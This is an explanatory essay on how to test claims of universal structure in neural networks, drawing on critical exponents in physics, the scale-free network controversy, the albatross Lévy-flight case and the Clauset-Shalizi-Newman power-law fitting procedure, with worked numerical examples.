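# How to test claims of universal mathematical structure inside neural networks

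## What it means to call a structure universal

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the outputs come out right. Two networks that start from different random weights finish with different ones. Researchers nevertheless often report universal structures, meaning mathematical patterns that appear in every network of a broad class. They report, for example, that variances inside the network fall off as a power law (one quantity varies as a fixed power of another), that related concepts sit at the corners of a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent), or that all large models approach one common geometry. Researchers studying complex systems made similar claims, such as that most real-world networks are "scale-free", and many of these claims weakened under proper tests.

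A universal structure would save researchers a great deal of work, because a finding about one model would apply to others. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, that detailed findings and the methods built on them may transfer readily between models if networks converge on the same internal representations. If networks share only broad computational patterns, they add, even a complete account of one model may fail to generalise to others.

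### From an input to a vector

Take a network small enough to work out by hand. Its input is an image of two pixels, each dark (0) or bright (2), and it has two internal units. Unit 1 adds twice the left pixel to the right pixel. Unit 2 adds the left pixel to twice the right pixel. (Many networks then replace negative totals with zero, which changes nothing here.)

| Image | Pixels | Unit 1, unit 2 |
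|---|---|---|
| Both dark | 0, 0 | (0, 0) |
| Left bright | 2, 0 | (4, 2) |
| Right bright | 0, 2 | (2, 4) |
| Both bright | 2, 2 | (6, 6) |

Each pair in the last column is a vector. This vector is the network's representation of that image, meaning the pattern of internal activity that the network uses to encode it. A large language model encodes its input the same way, with thousands of units at each layer.

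Both units respond to both pixels, so neither represents anything simple. But their sum is three times the total brightness, and their difference shows which side of the image is brighter. The sum and difference correspond to two directions in activation space, the space in which the vectors lie. A feature is a direction taken to represent a concept. Barez and colleagues define the term more broadly to include curved shapes, but they also require that changing the feature changes how the model behaves with respect to the concept, so correlation alone is not enough.

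The four vectors also form a small cloud of points centred on (3, 3). Their variance is 9 along the brightness direction and 1 along the left-right direction. Every cloud has perpendicular principal directions like these, and its eigenvalue spectrum is the list of variances along them, largest first, which here is 9, 1. A real layer's spectrum has hundreds or thousands of values. It follows a power law if the nth value is proportional to n to the power of minus alpha, where alpha is the exponent. If alpha is 1, the tenth value is a tenth of the first.

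In a real model nobody knows the features beforehand. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite each representation h as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions D. The coefficients z say how much of each entry to use, and most of them should be zero. Training minimises

$$\|h - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|,$$

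where the first term is the error of the reconstruction, the second is a charge for using entries, and every entry has length one.

For the toy network, a dictionary with one entry along (2, 1) for "left bright" and one along (1, 2) for "right bright" reproduces all four vectors exactly. If the dictionary can have a third entry along (1, 1), the penalty for the image with both pixels bright is about 8.9 using the two old entries and about 8.5 using the new one alone. Training therefore favours a "both bright" feature that the smaller dictionary lacked, even though the network is the same. Some of what an SAE finds thus depends on its size, which complicates any claim that all networks share certain features.

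### Universality in physics

The word comes from the study of phase transitions. A magnet loses its magnetisation M as it warms, and at a critical temperature T<sub>c</sub> the magnetisation reaches zero. In a fluid under enough pressure, the difference in density between liquid and vapour vanishes at a critical point in much the same way. Close to that point both quantities follow

$$M \propto (1 - T/T_c)^{\beta}$$

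with the same exponent β, although a magnetic crystal and a tank of argon have almost nothing in common at the scale of atoms. Sethna, in *Crackling Noise and Avalanches*, puts β at 0.325, give or take 0.005, for fluids, for magnets with a single preferred axis, and for the Ising model, a grid of arrows that point up or down and tend to match their neighbours. An ordinary smooth maximum would give one half.

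The agreement is close, though not perfect. *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* gives a theoretical value of 0.3265 ± 0.0003. The experiments it lists give 0.324 and 0.327 for liquid and vapour, 0.329 for several mixtures, and 0.325 and 0.331 for magnets. One fluid experiment gives 0.341, well outside its stated error. The critical temperature and the constant of proportionality differ from one material to the next, and experimenters have to measure them for each one.

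Physicists use a method called the renormalization group to explain why systems with different atomic details can share the same large-scale behaviour at their critical points. In the Ising model, for example, they can take a snapshot at the critical point, replace each block of nine arrows with one arrow that points the way the majority did, and repeat the process. Each round discards small-scale detail and leaves a system with slightly different effective interactions. After many rounds the system approaches a fixed point, which further rounds leave unchanged. Systems that begin very differently can approach the same fixed point, and they then share their large-scale behaviour, including their critical exponents. Such a family of systems is called a universality class. Leo Kadanoff gave the block argument in 1966, and he and Robert Griffiths each stated the universality hypothesis explicitly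 in 1971, according to *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice* (2022).

The details that do matter in the theory are the number of dimensions of space, the symmetry of the quantity that orders, and the range of the forces. Changing any of these can change the exponents. *Theories of Matter* (2010) explains that, in three dimensions, superfluids belong to the same class as magnets whose arrows can turn freely in a plane, while fluids at the liquid-gas critical point belong to a different one.

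Predictions this precise can fail. Sethna describes a model of the crackling that a magnet gives off as an external field increases. The model gave an exponent of 1.6, plus or minus 0.06, for the sizes of the magnetic avalanches, while real materials clustered around 1.27 and 1.5. Although 1.6 might have passed as close enough to 1.5, Sethna looked at how the boundaries between magnetic regions move in real magnets and found that they were flat and advanced in a way the model did not reproduce. He then turned to two other models whose exponents match the two clusters. For the Ising model, *Conformal bootstrap* (2025) reports calculations accurate to between seven and eight decimal places.

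This strict kind of universality does occur in neural networks, at least before training. In *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*, Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2023) followed pairs of inputs through very deep networks with random weights. The two signals become identical with depth when the weights are small and drift apart when they are large. Near the boundary between these cases, measurements from fully connected networks with different activation functions (the rule each unit applies to its summed input) all fall on one curve after rescaling by two constants. Convolutional networks, whose units each receive input from a small patch, fell into another universality class, so "neural networks" is too broad a class even where the physics applies in full.

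### The looser use

Most claims about trained networks use "universal" in a weaker sense, to mean that the pattern appeared in every network examined. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) collect a good deal of evidence of this type in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. Different architectures reach comparable performance, different datasets share statistical properties, and different networks learn similar representations. They compare this with the renormalization group, under which most details "wash out", and with convergent evolution in biology. They acknowledge that nobody fully knows the range of settings in which representations converge.

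Physics supplies that range. A physicist who knows the dimension, the symmetry and the range of the forces can predict β for a material that nobody has measured. A researcher who has found a pattern in forty networks has no comparable rule for predicting whether it will appear in another. The claim that the pattern is universal may still be true, but it extrapolates from a sample, and its strength depends on how varied the sample was and how tightly the researcher defined the pattern. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) notes that studies for and against universality differ drastically in scope and in what they count as equivalent, so some of their apparent contradictions may not be real.

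### Four parts of a claim

A universality claim bundles together four assertions, and each can fail while the others stand.

- The form is the pattern itself, stated so that one could recognise its absence.
- The scope is the class of networks over which the claim should hold: random starting weights (seeds), architectures, training data, modalities such as text or images.
- The mechanism is the process that produces the pattern.
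- The consequence is whatever else must be true, or becomes possible, if the structure is real.

The claim about β has all four. Its form is a number near 0.3265, and its scope is three-dimensional systems with short-range forces and a single up-or-down ordering quantity. Its mechanism is the approach to a common fixed point, and its consequence is that a grid of arrows predicts how a real fluid behaves.

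*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) states universality for networks as the claim that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit here is a set of features and the weights that connect them.

This form of the claim depends on what counts as "analogous". Olah and colleagues themselves point out that a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies could correlate strongly and still be importantly different features. Circuits raise the same difficulty. Zhong and colleagues (2023) reported that networks trained on the same data to add numbers modulo n (as on a clock face) learned entirely different circuits. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) revisited that task and concluded that universality might hold after all. The dispute is over which description of the networks should match. Models may also match in some respects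 and differ in others. *What, Where, and How* (2026) studied two models of computer code and found that both had dedicated circuitry for the same concepts, but processed those concepts at different depths and built up the circuits differently over layers.

The phrase "models and tasks" has no stated limit. The examples in *Zoom In* are curve detectors and detectors of high-to-low frequency boundaries in four image-recognition architectures, and some low-level features in models trained on photographs of places instead of objects. None of the examples come from language models. Olah and colleagues called their evidence anecdotal and left open whether low-level vision features were the rule or the exception.

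The sentence does not specify a mechanism, and several would fit. The models may share curves because they were all trained on photographs, because curves are an efficient code for images in any network, or because convolution favours them. Under the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, capable networks become more alike because they approach a single best model of reality. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, attribute the similarity to overlapping constraints, such as similar data, objectives and input channels. The two accounts make much the same predictions for networks built in similar ways, but they make different predictions about how those networks still differ. The remaining differences should be idiosyncratic noise if there is a single optimum, and systematic if constraints cause the similarity. The mechanism therefore affects how far the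 pattern should extend beyond the networks already examined.

*Zoom In* suggests that if universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and use it across models. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models "and hope they stop changing every year". Even if some form of universality is correct, Barez and colleagues warn that interventions may fail to transfer between models. For example, two models might both contain curve detectors, but an intervention designed for one might not help in the other.

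### Coins, cards and chance

The first step in checking the form is to work out what chance alone would produce. A null model is a full description of what the data would look like if the claimed structure were absent. Suppose a coin lands heads eight times in ten tosses. The null hypothesis is that nothing unusual is happening, which here means that the coin is fair. The p-value is the chance of getting eight or more heads with a fair coin, which is 56 in 1,024, or about 0.055. If eight tails would have been just as surprising, the p-value doubles.

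*The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), which gives the position of the American Statistical Association, defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. When we test whether a coin is fair, the p-value is not the probability that the coin is fair. It also doesn't measure the size of an effect. If a coin gave 51,000 heads in 100,000 tosses, the p-value would be below one in a billion, though hardly anyone would care about so small a bias. Networks produce millions of data points, so tiny p-values are easy to get.

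A likelihood is the probability of the observed data under a hypothesis, and it is used to compare hypotheses. For example, a particular sequence of eight heads and two tails is about 6.9 times as probable with a coin that has an 80% chance of heads as with a fair coin. That ratio overstates the evidence for the biased coin, because 80% was chosen to fit the data. If a 60% chance of heads had been chosen before the tosses, the ratio would be only 2.8. Because likelihoods only compare hypotheses, the better of two may still describe the data poorly.

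When comparing two networks, there is often no simple formula for the agreement expected by chance, so researchers estimate it by shuffling. If two networks each rank the same five pictures, a researcher can count the pictures that get the same rank from both, then shuffle one network's ranks many times and count again after each shuffle. This permutation test keeps each network's ranks and breaks only the pairing between them. Only one of the 120 possible orders matches on all five pictures, so perfect agreement has a p-value of 1/120, or about 0.008. The average number of matches under shuffling, called the chance baseline, is exactly one regardless of the number of pictures. A researcher who assumed that unrelated networks would have no matches would mistake that one match for shared structure.

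All these figures assume that the researcher chose the test before looking at the data. If a researcher runs twenty independent tests for patterns that do not exist, the chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 is about 64%. Wasserstein and Lazar ask researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored and every p-value they computed, because selectively reported p-values are nearly impossible to interpret.

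## Scale-free networks: a universal claim and its re-examination

The closest precedent for these claims comes from network science, which describes a system as nodes joined by links. The nodes may be web pages, film actors, proteins or power stations. A node's degree is the number of links it has, and a network's degree distribution is the share of nodes with each degree.

In 1999, Barabási and Albert reported in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* that the share of nodes with k links follows a power law at large k in networks that otherwise have little in common. In the three networks they plotted, the exponent alpha was 2.3 ± 0.1 for 212,250 film actors, linked if they had appeared in the same film, 2.1 ± 0.1 for incoming links to 325,729 web pages, and about 4 for the electrical grid of the western United States. The grid had only 4,941 nodes, and its power law was less clear. They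 also cited an earlier finding of 3 for scientific citations, and a footnote adds a computer chip and the 306-node nervous system of a worm.

If alpha is 2, nodes with 100 links are a hundred times rarer than nodes with 10, and nodes with 1,000 links are a hundred times rarer again. This ratio is the same at every scale, which is why the network is called "scale-free". The standard model at the time was the random graph of Erdős and Rényi, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link and degrees stay close to the average. The actors averaged about 29 links each. In a random graph with that average, the chance that a given node has ten times as many links is below one in 10<sup>100</sup>, whereas a network that follows a power law normally contains such hubs.

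### Why it looked like a law

Barabási and Albert also proposed a cause. Most real networks grow, and new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links, which is called preferential attachment. For example, a new web page is more likely to link to a famous page than to an obscure one. In their model, each step adds one node with m links, and the chance that a link goes to a particular node is proportional to that node's degree.

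The power law follows in a few lines. After t steps the network has about mt links, and so 2mt link ends. A node of degree k holds a fraction k/(2mt) of them. Each newcomer brings m links, so the node gains k/(2t) links per step on average. A node that joined at step s therefore has a degree of about m√(t/s) at step t. To have more than k links it must have joined before step m²t/k², and a fraction m²/k² of all nodes did. The share of nodes with a degree near k is the rate at which that fraction falls:

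$$p(k) \approx \frac{2m^2}{k^3}.$$

Alpha is therefore 3 for any value of m, and simulations gave 2.9 ± 0.1. The model needed both growth and preferential attachment to produce a power law. When Barabási and Albert let new nodes link at random, the distribution became exponential. When they kept the preference but stopped the growth, the network gained links until every node was connected to every other.

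Barabási and Albert wrote that the scale-free pattern held "independent of the system and the identity of its constituents", and expected it to be a generic property of many complex networks. Theorists soon worked out consequences. In most epidemic models, a disease must be infectious enough to pass a threshold before it can cause a large outbreak. Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, recalls the celebrated result that an infinite scale-free network with alpha below 3 has no such threshold. He traces much of the appeal of scale-free networks to complexity science, where universality was a central idea and researchers hoped to find simple rules behind very different systems.

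The resemblance to universality in physics was incomplete, though. Fluids and magnets share one value of β, while these exponents ran from 2.1 to 4 and the basic model allows only 3. Barabási and Albert pointed out that small changes to the model shift the exponent. For example, if a fraction p of the links is directed, alpha becomes 3 − p. This formula can match the exponents for the actors and the web but not the power grid, and unless somebody measures p separately, a match is weak evidence for the model. According to *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024), many researchers often took a power-law degree distribution as evidence of preferential attachment, even though a random network can have the same degrees without the many other features that preferential attachment produces.

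### Testing 928 data sets

For years, researchers usually tested for a power law by plotting the distribution on logarithmic axes, where a power law is a straight line. Holme recalls that if the plot was straight enough, they called it a power law. In 2009 Clauset, Shalizi and Newman published a statistical procedure to replace this judgement by eye.

*Scale-free networks are rare* (Broido and Clauset, 2019) applied that procedure to 928 network data sets from biology, social life, technology, transport and information. Many of these have more than one degree distribution. A directed network such as the web has incoming, outgoing and total degrees, and other networks have several layers or change over time. Broido and Clauset therefore converted each data set into one or more simple graphs. They discarded graphs that were too sparse or too dense to be plausibly scale-free, which left 3,662.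 For each remaining graph, they fitted a power law to the upper tail of the degree distribution, tested the fit, and compared it with four alternative distributions on the same tail.

Researchers had used "scale-free" to mean many different things, so Broido and Clauset set up graded categories that cover the common meanings.

| Category | Requirement | Share of data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Not Scale Free | Neither Super-Weak nor Weakest | 49% |
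| Super-Weak | In at least half of the graphs, no alternative beats the power law | 46% |
| Weakest | In at least half of the graphs, the test does not reject a power law (p ≥ 0.1) | 29% |
| Weak | Weakest, and the power law covers at least 50 nodes | 19% |
| Strong | Weak and Super-Weak, and alpha is between 2 and 3 in at least half of the graphs | 10% |
| Strongest | Strong in at least 90% of the graphs, and Super-Weak in at least 95% | 4% |

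The categories overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%. In the Weakest category, the power law is the null hypothesis, so a high p-value means only that the data do not contradict it. A graph with only a few nodes in its tail can pass because there is too little data to reject the power law. The 50-node requirement guards against this.

The power law also did poorly in comparisons with other distributions. The main alternative was the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the degree follows a bell curve. A log-normal can have a heavy tail, but it is not scale-free. It was the better model in 48% of data sets and the power law in 12%, while neither was clearly better in 40%. The stretched exponential was better than the power law in 47% of data sets and worse in 33%. Even the plain exponential, which has no heavy tail, was better more often than it was worse (41% to 33%). In 56% of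 data sets, the test favoured a power law with an exponential cutoff, which bends downwards at the highest degrees, over a pure one. All these comparisons used the part of the data that the power law fitted best, which biases them in its favour.

Broido and Clauset also ran a check that does not depend on fitting a curve. If alpha is between 2 and 3, the ratio of the average squared degree to the average degree should keep rising as networks get larger. They found little sign of this across the collection. Networks with a few hundred nodes often had larger ratios than networks thousands of times their size.

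The results varied by field. No social network reached the Strong category, whereas 28% of technological networks did. Among biological networks, 63% showed no evidence of scale-free structure, but 6% reached the Strongest category, most of them metabolic networks.

The biological figure depends heavily on one kind of network. Growth patterns of fungi and slime moulds made up 28% of the collection, and all of them were Not Scale Free, as expected for something that spreads across a surface. Broido and Clauset recalculated the shares without them. The Strongest category rose only from 4% to 5% and Strong from 10% to 13%, so they considered their conclusion robust. But Super-Weak rose from 46% to 65%, and by the same calculation, Not Scale Free falls from 49% to about 29%. Strong evidence is still rare without these networks, but it is no longer true that half of networks show no evidence.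 A survey of language models would have the same problem if a quarter of them were variants of one model.

### Objections to the test

Barabási objected that Broido and Clauset had tested for the wrong thing, because a pure power law appears only in the simplest model. Real networks also lose nodes, add links between existing nodes, and contain some nodes that are inherently better at attracting links. Theory predicts how each process changes the degree distribution. For example, links between existing nodes flatten it at low degrees, and it becomes a stretched exponential if a node's tendency to attract links grows more slowly than its degree. Barabási compared fitting a pure power law to every network with dropping a feather and concluding that Newton was wrong about gravity. He argued that researchers should instead fit the distribution that theory predicts for each network. If they know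 when each link appeared, they can also measure directly whether new links tend to go to well-connected nodes.

This is a reasonable defence of the mechanism, and if it is right, we would expect the frequent cutoffs. But it gives up the original form of the claim. If preferential attachment can produce power laws, cutoffs and stretched exponentials, hardly any heavy-tailed distribution would count against it, so evidence for it has to come from something other than the degree distribution. Broido and Clauset accept that such evidence is strong for scientific citations, but argue that if the mechanism operates more widely, other processes must heavily modify or even dominate it.

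Another objection concerns the share of a network's layers that must be scale-free for the whole network to count as scale-free. In *Problems with classification, hypothesis testing, and estimator convergence*, van der Hoorn, Voitalov and colleagues (2020) imagine a universe where every network has two layers, one scale-free and one not. Every network there counts as scale-free if the rule is "at least half", and none does if it is "more than half". Real cases come close to this. The number of citations a paper receives may follow a power law, while the number it makes depends on journals' rules about length, and it is not obvious why the second should affect whether the network counts as scale-free. Broido and Clauset tried the most permissive rule, under which one suitable degree sequence is enough. The Strong and Strongest categories then merge and contain 18% of data sets. The threshold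 therefore affects the result a good deal, though even 18% is far from universal.

van der Hoorn and colleagues also question the goodness-of-fit test, because even preferential attachment does not produce a pure power law. The exact distribution for the simplest version of the model is

$$p(k) = \frac{4}{k(k+1)(k+2)}.$$

This is 24% below 4/k³ at k = 10 and 3% below it at k = 100. A network needs many high-degree nodes before the procedure can fit only the part of the curve where the difference is negligible. When van der Hoorn and colleagues grew preferential-attachment networks with a known exponent of 2.1, the procedure tended to estimate the exponent wrongly and reject the power law until the networks had about 10,000 nodes. They put about 70% of the networks in Broido and Clauset's collection below that size.

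This seems to be the most damaging of the technical criticisms. Broido and Clauset reported that their scheme classified synthetic networks correctly, but that test covers only the sizes and models it included. The criticism does not invalidate their comparison with the log-normal, which does not use the same p-value. That comparison does, however, still test an exact power law against a model with one more adjustable parameter.

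### A looser definition

Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, would change the definition. They call a distribution a power law if it is "regularly varying", which includes every distribution of the form

$$p(k) = \ell(k)\,k^{-\alpha},$$

where ℓ(k) is a function that becomes nearly flat at large k, in the sense that ℓ(tk)/ℓ(k) approaches 1 for any fixed t. A constant qualifies, and so does a logarithm. At small degrees the distribution can have any shape at all. Preferential attachment meets this definition, and the log-normal does not.

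Voitalov and colleagues applied three established estimators of alpha to 115 networks with at least 1,000 nodes each, and counted a degree sequence as a power law if all three estimates were below 5. Of the undirected networks, 49% passed. Of the directed ones, 24% passed on both incoming and outgoing degrees and 82% on at least one. Of the networks with two types of node, such as users and the groups they join, 35% passed for both types and 74% for at least one. They concluded that scale-free networks are "definitely not as rare" as tests for pure power laws suggest. If alpha must be below 3, the range in which the result about epidemics holds, 29% of undirected networks pass, and 6% of directed networks pass on both degrees.

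Voitalov and colleagues acknowledge that the looser definition describes what happens as degrees go to infinity, so no finite network can confirm or refute it. In their example, 9,998 numbers in 10,000 are spread evenly over a short interval and the other two come from a power-law tail. This distribution is a power law by their definition, yet a sample of 1,000 will usually contain nothing from the tail. A distribution can also look like a power law when it is not one. In a version of preferential attachment where the probability of linking to a node is proportional to its degree to the power 1.15, the distribution is not a power law in the limit, but this would not be noticeable until the network had about 10<sup>17</sup> nodes. Hypothesis testing is therefore impossible for this class, and the cutoff at 5 is, in their words, "completely arbitrary". The looser definition includes the model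 that made scale-free networks famous, which the strict definition excludes, but it replaces a test that can detect the absence of a power law with a rule of thumb.

### Finite networks and infinite ones

No node can have more links than there are other nodes, so in a finite network any power law must break off somewhere. Serafino, Cimini and colleagues (2019), in *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects*, borrowed a method from the study of critical points to deal with this. If a network is scale-free apart from its limited size, the share P of nodes with degree k or more in a network of N nodes should follow

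$$P(k, N) = k^{-(\alpha - 1)} f(kN^{d}),$$

where d is a negative constant and f is the same function for every size. The power law then extends further in larger networks, by a predictable amount. Researchers rarely have the same network at several sizes, so Serafino and colleagues made smaller versions by deleting nodes at random until a quarter, half or three quarters remained. They then checked whether the curves for all four sizes fell onto one after rescaling.

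The test classified 98% of 1,000 simulated preferential-attachment networks as strongly scale-free and the rest as weakly scale-free. Serafino and colleagues then applied it to 185 real networks, after removing near-duplicates, including almost all of the fungal networks. They found that 27% were strongly scale-free, 23% were weakly scale-free, and 50% were not scale-free. The share that was not scale-free was highest among infrastructure networks (83%) and social networks (69%), and was only 30% among biological networks.

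The method is still used, for instance in *Scale-freeness under node removal* (2026), with the same cutoffs for strong and weak. Serafino and colleagues found that it rejects narrow log-normals but, at realistic sizes, can hardly tell very broad ones from power laws, which is the most disputed case. The range of sizes it compares is also narrow, since a network that has lost three quarters of its nodes is only four times smaller, and physicists prefer to compare sizes across several orders of magnitude.

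Holme thinks much of the disagreement comes from two uses of the term "scale-free". Some network scientists call a network scale-free if its degree distribution would approach a power law as the network kept growing by the same process. Failing a statistical test today is then weak evidence against this, because the network might pass once it is larger. Others apply the term to the network as it is now. Holme suggests keeping both meanings and calling the first "emergent" and the second "statistical" scale-freeness. This would settle the terminology, but emergent scale-freeness would still be very hard to establish, because a researcher would have to infer how the network grows and then extrapolate to infinite size.

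Small choices in fitting finite data can also change the conclusion. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, refitted 3,440 degree sequences from Broido and Clauset's collection. Degrees are whole numbers, so many nodes tie at the degree where the fitted tail begins, and a fit can include more or fewer of them. In 9.9% of the sequences, this choice alone moved alpha across 3, the boundary between finite and infinite variance. More data does not always fix the problem. On simulated preferential-attachment networks with a true alpha of 4, a standard 95% confidence interval contained the true value 52% of the time at 10,000 nodes and 58% at a million.

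### What is still in dispute

The surveys' results differ less than their titles suggest. Under each survey's most lenient standard, about half of the networks pass: 51% for Broido and Clauset, 50% for Serafino and colleagues, and 49% of the undirected networks for Voitalov and colleagues. The match is partly luck, since the surveys used different networks and standards, and two of them left out networks with fewer than 1,000 nodes. Still, none of the three supports the claim that the pattern appears regardless of the system. Voitalov and colleagues also agree with Broido and Clauset that one cannot infer the mechanism behind a degree distribution from the distribution itself, because quite different processes can produce the same one.

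Network scientists have not agreed on whether "scale-free" should refer to an exact form or to a limit, and the share of networks that qualify depends on which they choose. They also have not agreed on which population of networks to sample, so any percentage partly reflects which networks happen to be in a database. How often preferential attachment shapes real networks is also an open question, and answering it requires records of growth that most data sets lack. For many purposes the exact form may not matter. Holme reports that most colleagues had come to care more about whether a distribution is heavy-tailed than about whether a power law fits it, and Broido and Clauset note that a heavy tail is enough for some epidemic calculations.

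### The longest flights of the albatross

Both sides in the network dispute mostly trusted the data, but a smaller case from ecology depended on the measurements themselves. A Lévy flight is a random path whose step lengths have a power-law tail, so it mixes many short moves with rare, very long ones. In 1996 Viswanathan and colleagues reported that wandering albatrosses search the ocean this way.

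Their evidence came from loggers on the birds' legs that recorded whether the leg was wet or dry. *Changing measurements or changing movements* explains that researchers turn such records into flights by counting each unbroken run of dry periods as one flight. The 1992 wandering albatross records it describes come from loggers with a one-hour interval and contain 340 flights.

In 2007 Edwards and colleagues rechecked the original records and found that the longest "flights" were time spent on land. The analysis had counted dry periods as flight, but a logger also stays dry while the bird sits on its nest. Without those entries, the evidence for a power law disappeared. Data from newer loggers, which recorded every ten seconds, did not support a power law either. A few false values could change the result this much because the evidence for a power-law tail depends on the largest values, which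 are always few.

The idea later regained some support. *Lévy patterns in seabirds are multifaceted describing both spatial and temporal patterning* cites strong evidence that wandering albatrosses "do, after all, perform Lévy flights". Part of that evidence comes from Humphries and colleagues, who found power-law flight durations when food was scarce. This claim is narrower than the 1996 one because it ties the pattern to particular conditions.

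## How to test whether data follow a power law

*Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007; journal version 2009) describes a test with three steps: fit a power law to the tail of the data, check the fit, and compare it with the fits of alternative distributions. The test applies to any list of positive numbers, such as city populations or the sizes of the weights in a neural network. Broido and Clauset used it in their survey of 928 networks.

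### Why a straight line is weak evidence

A power law is a straight line with a slope of minus alpha on logarithmic axes, but data from other distributions can look straight too. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential, and all three plots looked roughly straight. A high R², the usual measure of how well a line fits, adds little evidence for a power law, because a log-normal can stay close to one over many orders of magnitude.

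The slope of the line can also be a poor estimate of alpha. Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 continuous values with a true alpha of 2.5 and estimated alpha in several ways.

| Method | Estimate of alpha |
|---|---|
| Line through a histogram with equal bins | 1.39 ± 0.05 |
| Line through a histogram with widening bins | 1.19 ± 0.02 |
| Line through the cumulative distribution, with equal bins | 2.480 ± 0.004 |
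| Line through the cumulative distribution, without bins | 2.4869 ± 0.0003 |
| Maximum likelihood | 2.50 ± 0.02 |

Both histogram fits missed the true value by more than 1, partly because the regression gives bins far out in the tail, which hold only one or two values each, as much weight as bins that hold thousands. Fits to the cumulative distribution, which is the share of values at least as large as x, came close, but their stated errors were far too small. The last of these fits was off by more than 40 times its stated error. Neighbouring points on a cumulative curve share most of their data, while ordinary regression assumes that they are independent.

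*Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* had already warned that line fits can be "grossly erroneous", and such errors had appeared in published results. Earlier researchers had reported exponents of 2.5 and 2.9 for the number of citations that scientific papers receive. Clauset and colleagues got 3.16 ± 0.06 from the same data.

### Step 1: fit the tail

Few real quantities follow a power law all the way down, so the fit starts at some minimum value, x<sub>min</sub>, and ignores everything below it. Above that point the power law is

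$$p(x) = \frac{\alpha - 1}{x_{\min}} \left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-\alpha}.$$

Maximum likelihood picks the alpha that makes the observed data most probable. For n values above x<sub>min</sub>, the logarithm of the likelihood is

$$n \ln(\alpha - 1) - n \ln x_{\min} - \alpha \sum_i \ln \frac{x_i}{x_{\min}}.$$

At the maximum its slope is zero, so n/(α − 1) equals the sum of the logarithms. The estimate and its standard error are therefore

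$$\hat\alpha = 1 + \frac{n}{\sum_i \ln (x_i/x_{\min})}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\hat\alpha - 1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Suppose the data are 1.2, 1.5, 2, 4 and 10, and x<sub>min</sub> is 1. The natural logarithms are 0.18, 0.41, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, which add up to 4.97. Alpha is 1 + 5/4.97, or about 2.0, and its standard error is about 1.0/√5, or 0.45. The range within two standard errors is 1.1 to 2.9, so five values are too few to estimate the exponent precisely. Clauset and colleagues suggest using at least 50.

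These formulas are for continuous data. When Clauset and colleagues applied them to whole numbers with a true alpha of 2.5, they got an estimate of 4.46. Replacing x<sub>min</sub> with x<sub>min</sub> − ½ in the formula for alpha brings the estimate within about 1% of the true value, provided x<sub>min</sub> is at least 6. For smaller x<sub>min</sub>, Clauset and colleagues solve an exact equation numerically.

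So far x<sub>min</sub> has been given, but usually it has to be estimated from the data too. If it is too low, the fit includes data that do not follow a power law, and the estimate of alpha is wrong. If it is too high, the fit discards usable data. In the example, raising x<sub>min</sub> to 2 leaves three values, and the estimate of alpha becomes 2.3 with an error of 0.75.

Clauset and colleagues choose x<sub>min</sub> using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fit. For the five values with x<sub>min</sub> = 1, the fitted share of values at or above x is x<sup>−1.006</sup>.

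| Value | Share of data at least this large | Share under the fit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The KS distance is 0.17. To choose x<sub>min</sub>, a researcher tries each observed value, refits alpha each time, and keeps the value with the smallest KS distance. In simulations, this worked well when at least about 1,000 values lay in the true power-law range.

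This rule for choosing x<sub>min</sub> tends to discard too much data. Drees, Janßen and colleagues (2018), in *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis*, studied samples that follow a power law exactly from the smallest value up, where keeping all the data is best. In large samples, the rule discarded more than half the data 8.4% of the time, and the variance of the estimated exponent was about 88% higher than if all the data had been kept. The formula for the error ignores that x<sub>min</sub> was chosen using the same data, and the resulting 95% intervals missed the true exponent more than 8% of the time.

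Estimates from real data can be much less stable than this. In a co-authorship network of theoretical physicists, Wang found that the rule kept only 58 of 9,875 nodes, which gave an alpha of about 7. When Wang restricted the search to tails of between 162 and 646 nodes, alpha was about 4.

### Step 2: check the fit

Maximum likelihood returns an exponent for any data at all, including data that look nothing like a power law. The KS distance measures how far the data are from the fit, but samples from a true power law also deviate by chance. Clauset and colleagues use simulation to work out how much deviation to expect:

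1. Record the KS distance between the real data and their best fit.
2. Build a synthetic data set of the same size. Above x<sub>min</sub>, draw values from the fitted power law. Below it, draw at random from the real values, and keep the two parts in the same proportion as in the real data.
3. Fit the synthetic data from scratch, with their own x<sub>min</sub> and alpha, and record their distance from that fit.
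4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of synthetic distances that are larger than the real one.

Drawing from a power law takes one line of code. If r is a random number between 0 and 1, then

$$x = x_{\min}(1 - r)^{-1/(\alpha - 1)}$$

has the right distribution. With x<sub>min</sub> at 1 and alpha at 2, an r of 0.5 gives 2, and an r of 0.99 gives 100.

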